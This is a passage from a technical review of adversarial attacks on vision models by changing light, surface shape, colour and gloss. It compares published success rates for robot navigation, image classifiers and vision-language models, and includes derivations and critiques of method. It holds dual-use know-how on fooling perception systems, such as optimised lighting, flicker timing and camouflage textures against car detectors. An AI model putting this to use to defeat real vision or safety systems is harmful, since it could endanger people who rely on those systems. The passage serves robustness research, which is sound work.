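where $p_t$ is the robot's position at step $t$, $G$ is the goal and $T$ is the number of steps. Distance from the goal counts for more late in the episode, when the robot has less time to recover. The attacker moves to the intensity with the higher score, or occasionally to the other one to avoid getting stuck, and tries again.

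The switching attack starts from the intensity that the static attack found. At every step, the attacker looks one step ahead with the light unchanged and with it switched, and switches it if that would turn the robot further away from its goal.

| Model and task | Random intensity | Static attack | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find object | 23.23% | 60.38% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, fetch | 75.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
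| SPOC, visit rooms | 23.75% | 52.44% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find object | 12.20% | 47.27% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch | 17.27% | 68.81% | 93.58% |
| FLaRe, visit rooms | 15.08% | 57.48% | 74.80% |

The figures are the attacker's success rates over the episodes that the robot completed under normal light. One random intensity, with no optimisation, made the robot fail in between 12.20% and 75.00% of them. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the view that ordinary lighting variation causes errors.

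Li and colleagues' percentages should not quite be taken at face value, because a robot can fail on a second attempt even if the light hasn't changed. They don't report how often that happens, but two of their figures for SPOC's object task, 23.23% and 60.38%, suggest that it does. No single number of starting episodes, up to the 200 they ran, gives both figures. The fractions 23/99 and 64/106 do fit, so the robot seems to have completed different numbers of episodes under normal light on different occasions.

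Chance could also explain much of the variation in their pilot study. They ran 200 episodes at each of 21 light intensities, and success rates varied irregularly over a range of nearly ten percentage points. If every episode were a coin toss, the 21 rates would typically spread over about 13 points. Chance would produce a smaller spread in real episodes, since some are easy and others hopeless, but the pilot on its own is still weak evidence that lighting affects success.

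Repeated runs help the static attack too. If the robot had a 5% chance of failing any run, whatever the light, it would fail at least once in twenty runs 64% of the time. A random intensity gets only one run. Rerunning the episodes under unchanged light, as many times as the attack does, would show how many of the failures in each column are due to the light.

Much of the switching attack's success comes from flicker itself. When Li and colleagues switched the light equally often but at random moments, the attack still reached 85.85% on SPOC's object task, compared with 96.23% with careful timing. Timing mattered more on FLaRe's fetch task (74.31% with random timing, 93.58% with careful timing). Household lights don't flicker like this, though. With at most three switches per episode, the attack on SPOC's object task reached only 65.09%, not much above the static attack.

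### One random light or the worst one

Researchers who optimise light can reply that Liu and colleagues found errors in 9.1% of cases under random light and 61.0% under optimised light. Testing each case with one random light would have missed most of the cases in which some light could cause an error.

Let $q_i$ be the share of the allowed lights that fool the classifier in case $i$. The average-case failure rate is the mean of the $q_i$. The worst-case rate is the share of cases in which $q_i$ is above zero, even if only barely. Between the two lies the rate for an attacker who tries $n$ random lights on each of $N$ cases:

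$$R_n=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-q_i)^n\right]$$

A random baseline of 9.1% fixes $R_1$ but only loosely constrains the fooling rate for larger numbers of random lights. If every case had $q_i=0.091$, ten random lights would fool the classifier 61% of the time, as often as the optimiser did, and derivatives would be just a convenience. But if 9.1% of cases fail under almost any light and the others only under very rare ones, a thousand random lights might hardly raise the rate. Liu and colleagues tested too few random lights to distinguish these possibilities.

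The number of controls gives some reason to think that optimisation matters. Suppose an attacker has $d$ controls, each free to move by the same amount in either direction, and each with an equal and roughly linear effect on the classifier's score. Setting every control to its most harmful limit shifts the score by $\sqrt{3d}$ times as much as a typical random setting does. For a single dimmer that factor is 1.7, so a few random tries achieve most of the shift an optimiser could. For the 27 lighting coefficients that matter most on a matte object it is 9, and random draws essentially never produce a shift that large. The coefficients have unequal effects, which makes the true factor smaller, but the difference between one control and 27 is still large.

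The number of lighting controls would explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' attacker controls a single dimmer, so trial and error is enough. Madan and colleagues describe each lamp with 11 numbers, and a modest search works. Liu and colleagues' attacker sets 147 coefficients, and this is where the gap between random and optimised light is widest. The gap also appears with few controls when the model is good. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) shone simulated spotlights on a robot arm. The strongest model they tested failed 4% of the time under normal light, 5% under random spotlights and 12% under spotlights found by search.

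The view that ordinary lighting variation already causes errors explains why networks fail on a fifth or more of random scenes from their own training distribution. The optimisers' account doesn't explain these failures, since nobody optimised those scenes. But the ordinary-variation view doesn't easily explain why random light has only a small effect on the better robot models.

The two rates can also converge in use. A camera that records the same doorway for months does so under many different lights, which amounts to a large $n$. If each light independently has a 1% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error across a hundred lights is 63%, even without an attacker.

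## How often a change of light alone flips a decision

Depending on the study, an attacker who changes only the light can make a network misclassify between 14% and 61% of the images it had classified correctly. The results vary mostly because the studies differ in how much the light may change, how long the attacker searches, and how confident the network was to begin with.

The last two columns of the table give success rates for changes to the light alone. Madan and colleagues tested seven networks, and the table shows the results for their standard ResNet.

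| Study and network | Lighting numbers the attacker sets | Limit | Test pictures | Random light | Chosen light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-101 | 147 | Each number within 0.1 of its start | Correctly labelled renders of 75 objects | 9.1% | 61.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues, AlexNet | 8,192 | 120 small steps, pixel changes cut off at 18 levels | 233 renders, the ones ResNet-34 was surest of | Not reported | 29.6% |
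| Zeng and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 8,192 | Same | Same | Not reported | 14.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues, question answering | 8,192 | Same | 100 random scenes with every question answered correctly | Not reported | 48.7% |
| Madan and colleagues, ResNet18 | 11 per lamp, one to four lamps | 15 rounds of search | 20 correctly labelled renders, ten repeats | Not reported | 42% |

Zeng and colleagues' attacker has the most controls but the lowest success rate. They describe an environment map of 8,192 numbers, one brightness for each direction, so the attacker can't tint the light. On a matte object, only about nine combinations of those numbers make a noticeable difference, compared with about 27 for Liu and colleagues' attacker, nine for each colour.

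### Why 61% and 14% are compatible

Liu and colleagues let the picture change much more. Their limit applies to lighting coefficients and Zeng and colleagues' to pixels, but the band multipliers $A_l$ convert one into the other. If every coefficient moves by 0.1 in whichever direction does most to a given pixel, the pixel changes by

$$|\Delta I|=0.1\,\rho\sum_l|A_l|\sum_m|Y_l^m(n)|$$

For any surface direction $n$, the squares of the $2l+1$ harmonics in band $l$ add up to $(2l+1)/4\pi$. Their absolute values add up to the most when they are all equal, which gives $(2l+1)/\sqrt{4\pi}$. Putting this into the formula for bands 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 gives

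$$|\Delta I|\le0.1\,\rho\,(0.886+1.772+1.108+0.332+0.180)\approx0.43\,\rho$$

A white patch with albedo 1 can therefore change by at most 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true maximum is slightly lower, roughly 0.4, because no single direction makes the harmonics equal in every band. Zeng and colleagues' cut-off of 18 levels is about 0.07 on the same scale, a sixth of that maximum.

This comparison assumes that the levels run from 0 to 255, that stored pixel values are proportional to the light and that no pixel reaches the top of the scale. It also uses Liu and colleagues' formula, which does not divide the albedo by $\pi$. With that division and the same coefficients, the bound would be 0.14, still twice the other limit.

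An attack may stop well short of its limit, so the size of the actual changes matters too. In Zeng and colleagues' successful lighting attacks, the typical change was 1.5% of full brightness in each colour for AlexNet and 1.7% for ResNet-34. Pushing all of Liu and colleagues' coefficients to the limit typically changes a patch of albedo 0.6 by about 9%, five or six times as much. That ratio is probably inflated, because the smaller figures are averages over the whole picture, including background that the light may not have touched. If the object filled a quarter of the frame, the change on the object would be twice as large, and the ratio would fall to about three.

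If the success rate rises in proportion to the size of the change, cutting Liu and colleagues' limit to between a third and a sixth of its value would lower their 61% to between 20% and 10%. The 14% for ResNet-34 lies in that range. This shows that one network could produce both figures, but it doesn't predict what would happen under the tighter limit, because the proportionality is a guess.

The choice of pictures widens the gap further, because Zeng and colleagues attacked the ones that the network labelled most confidently. If only two labels compete, a picture labelled with 60% confidence starts with log-odds of 0.4, and one at 99% starts with 4.6. If a change of light also shifts the log-odds in proportion to its size, the second picture needs a change eleven times as large to flip its label.

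The two networks had also learned different tasks. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on renders of 55 kinds of object and tested it on similar renders. Liu and colleagues' network had learned 1,000 labels from photographs. With so many labels, some are close to "T-shirt", such as "miniskirt" and "sweatshirt", so a smaller change is enough to switch the network's answer to one of them. A network trained on renders can still be fooled, though, as Madan and colleagues' results show.

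### Photographs taken under different lamps

Attack rates don't measure how often ordinary lamps cause errors in real photographs. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, using a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in an otherwise dark room. They displayed 2,000 pictures from a 200-category subset of ImageNet and photographed each one with the lamps on and off. For each picture and lamp state, they took five shots with automatic exposure, plus 27 or 64 with fixed combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The data set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

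A ResNet-50 labelled 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy on the photographs was as follows:

| | Five best fixed settings | Automatic exposure | Five worst fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps on | 79.0% | 34.4% | 4.5% |
| Lamps off | 78.5% | 30.0% | 6.2% |

Camera settings affect accuracy far more than the lamps do here. Accuracy falls by over 70 percentage points from the best settings to the worst, while switching the lamps changes it by less than five points in any column. Under automatic exposure, the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points across four networks. They made a larger difference at fixed settings, where the camera can't compensate for the extra light, but Baek and colleagues report only the largest difference for each network. These range from 11.7 to 18.2 points, and a typical setting presumably shows less.

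A fall in accuracy gives only a minimum for how many decisions flip, because pictures that go from wrong to right offset some that go from right to wrong. If accuracy falls from 34.4% to 30.0%, at least 4.4 of every 34.4 correct answers, or 13%, have become wrong. The same calculation gives about 3% for DINOv2, a much stronger network. These minimums use the same measure as the attack rates, but under automatic exposure the camera's settings may have changed along with the lamps.

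A screen is also a poor substitute for a real object. It gives off its own light, and because it is flat, moving a lamp can't shade one side of the pictured object more than the other. The lamps mostly add reflected light over the image. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may miss how light interacts with real three-dimensional objects, so the small effect they found from the lamps doesn't rule out a larger one on a real chair or shoe.

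A successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses subjects that give off no light of their own instead of a glowing screen. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) based these subjects on 1,000 pictures of the same kind and took 192,000 photographs under six combinations of a left and a right lamp. They also proposed choosing the camera settings by photographing the scene several times and keeping the shot on which the network is most confident.

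In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on both data sets. CLIP scores how well a text fits a picture, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of labels.

| | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Automatic exposure | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| Most confident of 27 settings | 82.5% | 61.1% |

Better camera settings recover 87% of the lost accuracy on the screen photographs, but only 47% on the subjects that don't glow. The lamps probably cause some of the remaining loss, since they have more influence when they are the only source of light. But photographing a picture a second time also degrades it, and the shot classified with the most confidence isn't always the best one. Im and colleagues raised accuracy on the subjects that don't glow from 61.1% to 67.3% by combining several shots and choosing them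 differently.

Some of these errors originate in the photograph, because once a bright area has saturated the sensor, no later adjustment can bring back the detail. When Im and colleagues added variations in hue, saturation and brightness to software that adapts CLIP to each photograph, accuracy mostly fell. But poor photographs and poor accuracy don't always go together. Baek and colleagues noticed that some shots from the settings with the worst accuracy were easier for people to interpret than some from the settings with the best.

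A cleaner test would use real objects, a fixed camera and a moving light. The photographs in *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (Murmann and colleagues, 2019) would suit this well. They show over a thousand indoor scenes, each under 25 lights, made by pointing a flash at the surrounding walls and ceiling so that the reflected light came from a different direction each time. The photographs store a very wide range of brightness, so a researcher could set the exposure afterwards and separate its effect from the light's.

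The paper demonstrates estimating light, relighting pictures and correcting colour, but not classifying objects. *VPR-Bench* (2020) uses two of the scenes to test whether software recognises a place when the light changes. With 25 lights per scene, researchers could use the same photographs to measure both the worst-case rate, which is the share of scenes whose label ever changes, and the average-case rate, which is the share whose label changes between a typical pair of lights.

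### Relighting photographs to fool vision-language models

Two attacks from 2025 target vision-language models by relighting existing photographs with the image generator IC-Light.

*When Lighting Deceives* introduces the Illumination Transformation Attack, which describes the light as three soft spots. Each has a position $(x_i,y_i)$ in the picture, an intensity $I_i$ between 0.5 and 1, and a radius $r_i$ between 10 and 50 pixels, so the attacker sets 12 numbers. At a point $z$ the total light is

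$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}I_i\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

IC-Light then redraws the photograph to match. The spots have no depth, so IC-Light determines how their light falls on an object.

The search uses CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Madan and colleagues also used, with 20 candidates per round for up to 200 rounds. It looks for light that makes the correct label less likely, with a penalty for visible change and another for spots that come too close together. (The printed formula combines these terms with inconsistent signs, but the intention is clear.)

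The test used 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and a list of 80 labels. The paper reports accuracy before and after the attack. The table converts these accuracies into the minimum share of correct answers lost, so the results can be compared with those of the attacks on rendered scenes.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Lost under random light | Lost under optimised light |
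|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 27% | 53% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 28% | 45% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 5% | 14% |

The largest model, EVA-CLIP, is the most robust to changes in light. Factors other than size also matter, since the OpenAI and Meta models have the same design but lose 45% and 35% respectively.

Random light causes between a third and two thirds as many errors as optimised light here, compared with about a seventh in Liu and colleagues' experiment. That fits the argument about the number of controls, because an optimiser has less to gain from adjusting 12 numbers than 147. The search may try up to 4,000 lights, so comparing it with the best of 4,000 random lights would be fairer and might close much of the remaining gap.

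A more basic problem with the random column is that IC-Light redraws the whole photograph and may blur or alter a small object while changing the light. The experiment lacks a control that runs each photograph through IC-Light with lighting close to the original and classifies the result. If OpenCLIP lost, say, 15% of its correct answers in that control, over half of its 27% loss under random light would come from the redrawing, not the change of light.

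The pictures also misled models that weren't used in the search. Light optimised against OpenAI's CLIP lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6, a question-answering model, from 64% to 43%. Random light lowered it to 50%, a drop two thirds as large.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, give the attacker far more freedom. Their attack, LightD, works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o looks at the photograph and suggests two colours of light and a direction.
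2. A program paints a smooth gradient from one colour to the other.
3. IC-Light relights the photograph to match the gradient.
4. The attacker adjusts the two colours and the balance between them, seven numbers in all, using derivatives of the model's error.
5. The attacker then adjusts the gradient picture itself, pixel by pixel, averaging the derivatives over several resized copies.

Steps 4 and 5 send derivatives back through IC-Light, which *When Lighting Deceives* treats as non-differentiable. The obstacle there may have been computing cost.

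On questions about COCO pictures, LightD lowered the accuracy of the BLIP model from 86.5% to 58.3% and that of its successor, BLIP2, from 56.8% to 40.3%. At least 33% of BLIP's correct answers and 29% of BLIP2's became wrong. Yang and colleagues report no baseline of unoptimised random light. When they replaced GPT-4o's suggested starting colours with random ones and optimised those, the attack worked almost as well. GPT-4o mainly contributes to how the picture looks.

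Most of LightD's strength comes from the last step, adjusting the gradient's pixels. Yang and colleagues scored BLIP2's captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions written by people. The score fell from 1.330 for the original photographs to 1.136 when only the colours and their balance were adjusted, 0.868 when only the gradient's pixels were, and 0.811 when both were. An attacker limited to something like a coloured lamp therefore achieves a little over a third of the full effect. The relevant result for light alone is 1.136, because a gradient with freely adjustable pixels hardly describes light any more, and IC-Light may carry some of its fine pattern into the finished picture.

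*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) repeats the COCO test with a different kind of light. The attacker adds one half-transparent coloured triangle to the photograph and sets its position, size, shape and colour. The triangle covers at most about 5% of a square photograph, but it turns between 63% and 88% of the four CLIP models' correct answers into wrong ones.

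That is more than relighting the entire scene achieves, but the digital triangle is more like a sticker than like lamplight. It has sharp edges, can be any colour, and doesn't depend on which way the surface underneath faces. The result therefore belongs with attacks that add a pattern to an object, even though someone could produce such a triangle with a flashlight.

The models in these experiments are old. Even the 2026 paper attacks LLaVA-1.6, from early 2024, and older CLIP models. EVA-CLIP's robustness gives some reason to expect lower rates from the much stronger models of late 2026, but results from one model are weak evidence of a trend.

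### Whether the correct label survives

Zeng and colleagues' altered pictures almost certainly still show the same object, because a 1.5% change in brightness is too small to hide a chair. The relighting attacks alter pictures much more and have weaker safeguards.

*When Lighting Deceives* uses a measure called LPIPS to discourage visible change during the search. LPIPS passes the pictures before and after the change of light through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. But LPIPS is only a penalty with a weight of 0.1, so the search can still favour a light that makes the picture look very different if that light fools the model thoroughly enough.

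GPT-4o rated the pictures for naturalness on a four-point scale. The originals scored 3.65, randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56, and optimised ones between 2.11 and 2.17. Relighting itself therefore accounts for most of the loss in naturalness, and optimising the light to deceive the models adds little. An unnatural look doesn't by itself explain the errors, because an earlier attack that adds patches of natural-looking light scored 2.07 to 2.32 but lowered the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points. The ratings covered naturalness, physical consistency and signs of tampering. They don't measure how recognisable the subject is, since a cat can be obvious in a picture that scores badly or lost in shadow in one that looks natural.

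Yang and colleagues define their attack so that a person must see the same content before and after, but their search rewards pictures that CLIP scores as similar to the original. That score is a questionable measure of what a person would see, because changes of light often cause CLIP to make errors.

The quality measure is NIQE, a formula that compares a picture's statistics with those of undistorted photographs, where lower is better. In one captioning test on COCO, the originals scored 9.53 and the relit pictures 8.65, which would make the relit pictures more natural than the real photographs. In another, the originals scored 5.79 and the relit pictures 9.78. NIQE doesn't measure whether the objects in a picture are still recognisable.

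Some indirect evidence suggests that most of the relit pictures remain readable. LLaVA-1.6 kept about two thirds of its accuracy on pictures optimised against its own image encoder, which would be hard if the objects had disappeared. Some questions are easy to guess without the picture, so the true share of readable pictures could be lower. A better check, short of asking people, would be to run EVA-CLIP on the pictures that fooled OpenCLIP. Any picture that EVA-CLIP labels correctly must still contain enough information to identify the object, so OpenCLIP's mistake on it would be a genuine error.

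## What surface normals and material reflectance add

An object's owner can bend, paint or polish it, but rarely controls the light that falls on it outdoors. *MeshAdv* uses this as an argument against attacks on lighting. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, changing the surface normals fooled the networks almost nine times in ten, while changing the material rarely worked. However, many of the altered normals may not match any possible surface. "Material" also covers both colour and gloss, which give an attacker very different amounts of control.

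### Normals that belong to no surface

Zeng and colleagues let the normal at each pixel change independently of its neighbours. *MeshAdv* objects that changing a flat map of normals under a fixed camera "may also produce implausible shapes". It doesn't explain why, but neighbouring normals on a continuous surface constrain each other, so normals changed independently may not fit any real surface.

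Let $z(x,y)$ be the height of the visible surface towards the camera. Its slopes are $p=\partial z/\partial x$ and $q=\partial z/\partial y$, and its normal is

$$n=\frac{(-p,\,-q,\,1)}{\sqrt{1+p^2+q^2}}$$

Any normal that faces the camera can be turned back into a pair of slopes. But the slopes at different pixels fit together into one smooth surface only if

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial y}=\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}$$

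since both sides equal $\partial^2z/\partial x\,\partial y$. Mathematicians call this condition integrability.

If an attacker changes surface normals directly, the result may not match any possible surface. For example, on a flat surface, the attacker could change the slope along the bottom edge of a one-pixel square to 0.1, a tilt of 5.7 degrees, and leave the other three edges level. A path from the bottom left corner to the top right would then climb 0.1 pixel widths if it followed the bottom and right edges, but would stay level if it followed the left and top edges. No surface has these normals, because the top right corner would need two different heights.

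A picture of $N$ pixels has $2N$ slopes but only $N$ heights, so requiring the slopes to come from a real surface halves the number of values the attacker can choose freely. It needn't halve the attack's effect. Suppose the surface is matte and a lamp shines from the left, 45 degrees away from the camera's direction. The slope of 0.1 along the bottom edge faces the lamp and makes its patch 9.5% brighter. To make the surface possible, the attacker can let the right-hand edge drop by 0.1. That slope runs across the light and dims its patch by only 0.5%, so the change barely weakens the attack.

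When noise covers a whole picture, the corrections needed to turn it into a real surface add up. If every pixel slopes up or down by 0.1 at random along its row, two neighbouring rows typically differ in height by a full pixel width after 50 pixels. The surface between them then slopes at 45 degrees, which dims that patch by 29%, three times the change the attacker wanted. A real surface therefore can't reproduce every pattern of shading, and Zeng and colleagues' success rates for normals probably overstate what reshaping an object could achieve. Repeating their attack on heights instead of normals would show by how much.

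*MeshAdv* moves the corners of a mesh, so the normals always belong to an actual shape. Its results suggest that an attack can succeed under this restriction. The objects came from seven categories, each object had a single uniform colour, and each category appeared under 72 combinations of camera and light. DenseNet and Inception-v3, two networks trained on photographs, labelled all the starting pictures correctly. The attack tried to make each category look like each of the other six, and it succeeded at least 98.6% of the time for every target, despite a penalty that encouraged neighbouring corners to move together. Moving corners also changes an object's outline, so shading may not account for all of the attack's success.

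### Repainting one pixel at a time

A pixel attack on a matte object amounts to repainting it point by point. If $E_i$ is the light reaching the patch behind pixel $i$, with any constant factors included, changing the pixel by $\Delta I_i$ takes an albedo change of

$$\Delta\rho_i=\frac{\Delta I_i}{E_i}$$

If red, green and blue each have their own albedo, repainting the object can also match the attack's colours. Brightening a pixel by 0.03 requires raising the albedo by 0.0375 where $E_i$ is 0.8, and by 0.3 in a dim corner where $E_i$ is 0.1. Repainting fails only where the albedo would have to be below 0 or above 1, or where the pixel shows the background instead of the object.

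An attacker who can set one albedo per mesh triangle has slightly less freedom, but still enough to fool a classifier. When *MeshAdv* changed the triangles' colours instead of moving their corners, it again succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. The average colour change was between 0.011 and 0.013, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

Changes to albedo and changes to surface normals have different effects when the light moves. A patch with 9.5% more albedo than its neighbours looks 9.5% brighter whether the lamp is on the left or the right. A patch with a slope of 0.1 facing the left-hand lamp is 9.5% brighter than flat ground under that lamp, but 10.4% darker under the right-hand one. Switching lamps can therefore reverse the pattern of light and dark that an attack on normals produces.

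To attack pictures from a second renderer whose settings are unknown, *MeshAdv* first estimates the camera from the object's outline, then the light from the picture's brightness, and then reshapes the object. During the reshaping, it adds random changes to both estimates so that the attack doesn't depend on getting them exactly right.

### One gloss setting for a whole object

Unlike albedo, gloss concerns how tightly a surface concentrates the light it reflects. A simple BRDF with both, a version of what graphics programmers call the Blinn-Phong model, is

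$$f_r=\frac{\rho}{\pi}+\frac{k}{\pi\alpha^2}\,(n\cdot h)^{\,2/\alpha^2-2}$$

Here $h$ is the direction halfway between the light and the camera, $k$ is the strength of the highlight and $\alpha$ is the roughness. A roughness near 0 gives a tight, mirror-like highlight, and a roughness of 1 spreads it out completely. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f_r}{\partial k}=\frac{(n\cdot h)^{\,2/\alpha^2-2}}{\pi\alpha^2},\qquad
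\frac{\partial f_r}{\partial\alpha}=-\frac{2k}{\pi\alpha^3}\,(n\cdot h)^{\,2/\alpha^2-2}\left[1+\frac{2}{\alpha^2}\ln(n\cdot h)\right]$$

For a single lamp, multiplying either one by the light's intensity and the cosine of the angle between the surface normal and the direction to the light gives the derivative of the pixel's value.

The term in square brackets equals 1 at the centre of the highlight and becomes negative once the angle between $n$ and $h$ exceeds about $\alpha$ radians. Roughening the surface therefore dims the middle of a highlight and brightens its rim. With $k=0.1$, raising the roughness from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers the glossy part of the BRDF by 17% at the centre, from 0.796 to 0.658, and raises it by 42% at 20 degrees from the centre, from 0.040 to 0.057.

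An attacker with one roughness value for the whole object can choose how far the highlight spreads, but can't brighten one side of the rim and darken the other. Changing $k$ makes the whole highlight stronger or weaker. At 45 degrees from the centre, the glossy part is less than a millionth, so neither setting has a visible effect there. Two settings can move the picture in only two directions, while someone who can repaint every pixel has hundreds of thousands. Zeng and colleagues' 108 material numbers allow more, but they also apply to the entire object.

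Varying the roughness from point to point would restore local control, but only inside the highlights. Someone might vary it with patches of clear varnish, which would be hard to notice from most angles.

Gloss also makes impossible normals harder to repair, because a highlight's brightness depends on slopes in both directions. The sideways slope of 0.1 that dimmed the matte patch by 0.5% would dim the glossy reflection by 21% at the centre of a highlight with roughness 0.2.

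### Why sharp highlights need detailed light

A matte surface blurs the light so heavily that nine spherical-harmonic coefficients per colour are nearly enough. A glossy one blurs it less. For a fairly smooth surface seen from straight in front, the highlight keeps a fraction of roughly

$$e^{-\alpha^2l(l+1)}$$

of the light's amplitude in band $l$, relative to band 0. At a roughness of 0.2, it keeps 19% in band 6, where a matte surface keeps 1.6%. Including every band that keeps at least 1% means going up to band 10, which takes 121 coefficients per colour. At a roughness of 0.05 the last such band is 42, and the number of coefficients is 1,849.

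Liu and colleagues' 49 spherical harmonic coefficients would blur a sharp highlight. *R-PGA*, which does model gloss, uses spherical harmonics only for light that has already bounced, which is usually smoother.

Gloss helps an attacker who controls the light, because a glossy object can respond noticeably to a hundred or more lighting controls per colour. Gloss may therefore matter more because it makes lighting attacks easier than because an attacker can change it directly.

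### Derivatives for shadows, bounces and gloss

Liu and colleagues' renderer leaves out cast shadows, repeated bounces of light and gloss. A few months after their paper first appeared, *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling* (Li, Aittala and colleagues, 2018) presented a differentiable renderer that handles all three.

The hard part is what happens at edges. Suppose the edge of an object crosses a pixel, with colour $f_u$ on one side and $f_l$ on the other. If the object covers a share $a$ of the pixel, then

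$$I=a f_u+(1-a)f_l,\qquad \frac{\partial I}{\partial x}=(f_u-f_l)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

when the object moves by $x$ and the two colours stay the same. An ordinary ray tracer sends rays through random points in the pixel and averages the colours they find. Each ray lands on one side of the edge or the other, and the colour there doesn't change with a tiny movement. Differentiating ray by ray therefore gives zero, even though the object now covers more of the pixel.

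Li and colleagues add rays along the edge. At each point they sample, they compare the colours just either side of the edge and multiply the difference by how fast the edge moves. The same method works for shadows. From a point on a table, the edge of a vase divides a lamp into a visible part and a hidden part, and comparing the two sides gives the derivative of the shadow. Colour varies smoothly with albedo, roughness and highlight strength, so automatic differentiation can compute those derivatives.

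The results agreed with trial changes to within 1%, but trial changes needed 100 to 1,000 times as many rays for the same accuracy. Runs took from a second to a minute, roughly 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the picture alone. A user has to replace perfect mirrors with surfaces of very low roughness and point lights with small glowing panels.

Another test adjusted 177 camera, material and lamp parameters until a rendered room almost matched a photograph. The material derivatives were good enough to guide that search, so an attacker could use them too.

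The only adversarial example uses a rendered stop sign. VGG16, a network trained on photographs, initially labelled it "street sign" with 53% confidence and "traffic light" with 14.5%. Gradient descent then lowered both scores. After five steps the top label was "handrail" at 26.8%, ahead of "street sign" at 20.2%, and after 25 steps the two original labels totalled 3.39%.

The search changed 2,256 numbers: the camera's position and direction, the light's intensity, the sun's position, the sign's position and rotation, and the positions of the corners in the sign's mesh. Only a handful describe light and none describes material, so nearly all the rest must be corner coordinates. The example doesn't show how much the light contributed. Li and colleagues don't offer it as a reliable way to attack networks, because rendered scenes have different statistics from real ones.

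### Attackers with better renderers still repaint

By 2025, attackers could use renderers that simulated far more physics than Liu and colleagues' did, but they still mostly changed colour. *UNDREAM* connects the Mitsuba renderer to the Unreal game engine. The user chooses sunny, cloudy, dark or rainy conditions, and the optimiser changes only the object's texture. The conversion steps listed in the paper transfer the positions of the camera and objects but not the lights, so attacking the lighting would take extra work.

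*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) uses a simple differentiable renderer to draw a vehicle with the adversarial texture and a more realistic one to draw it with the original texture. It describes realistic rendering as either non-differentiable or too complex for making such textures. Differentiable realistic renderers had existed since 2018, but the amount of computation is a fair concern when an attack needs thousands of pictures. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) does include a BRDF, direct light and reflections from the surroundings in a differentiable renderer, which it uses to optimise camouflage.

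*R-PGA* has the most detailed material model of these attacks. It builds on Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. The renderer provides derivatives for gloss as well as colour, yet the attack's update formula changes only the albedo:

$$\mathbf a\leftarrow\mathbf a-\eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf a}\mathcal J$$

where $\mathcal J$ measures how confidently a detector finds the car and $\eta$ is the step size. The light is a condition that the camouflage has to survive. The program keeps a running score for each combination of light and camera position, and practises most on those where the camouflage has been failing.

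An earlier version of the attack had a colour problem similar to the one with impossible normals. Standard Gaussian splatting uses spherical harmonics to make each blob's colour depend on the viewing direction. This allowed the optimiser to put different patterns on the same spot for different cameras, which no single printed sticker can do. Storing albedo separately fixed the problem.

The separate material model also made the attack stronger. Across six detectors, the average precision (a score for how well they find the car) was 0.613 for the unaltered car. It fell to 0.126 under camouflage made without the material model and to 0.068 under camouflage made with it. Modelling gloss and light therefore seems to help even when the attacker changes neither.

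### Has anyone tested adversarial materials?

Hull and colleagues count 15 attacks on texture and two on illumination in their survey, but they define texture to include both colour and reflectance, so they would group an attack on gloss with attacks on colour. All the attacks from 2025 and 2026 described above would also count as texture attacks.

Hull and colleagues attribute the neglect of light to a lack of tools for controlling it realistically across a whole scene. That can't be the full explanation, since Li and colleagues' renderer has offered derivatives for light and material since 2018. Texture is also a better choice for most attackers because they can change it spot by spot, it keeps its contrast when the light changes, and it can be printed.

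Liu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that extending their derivatives to materials "could enable 'adversarial materials'". Zeng and colleagues had already tried one kind of material attack, using a single BRDF per object. The closest later test is in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* (Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, 2023), which rendered 56 traffic signs and attacked a classifier that was 95% accurate on ordinary renderings. Each parameter could change by up to 20% of its range, and each search had 225 tries per picture.

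| What the attacker controls | Accuracy under random search | Accuracy under their search |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and light position (7 numbers) | 60% | 46% |
| The same, plus light colours and the sign's shininess (17 numbers) | 38% | 20% |

The ten extra numbers lowered the classifier's accuracy by another 26 percentage points, but probably only one of them describes shininess and the other nine describe the colours of the light. The same additions lowered accuracy by another 22 points under random search, so most of the extra drop didn't depend on a sophisticated search method.

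A traffic sign is a poor object for testing gloss. It is flat, so every point has the same normal, and the light in these scenes comes from one direction. For a sign 60 centimetres wide at a distance of 10 metres, the halfway direction $h$ varies by less than two degrees from one side to the other. Changing the shininess therefore brightens or dims the sign almost evenly, as changing the light's intensity would. On a curved object such as a kettle or a car, a highlight covers only part of the surface and moves when the camera moves.

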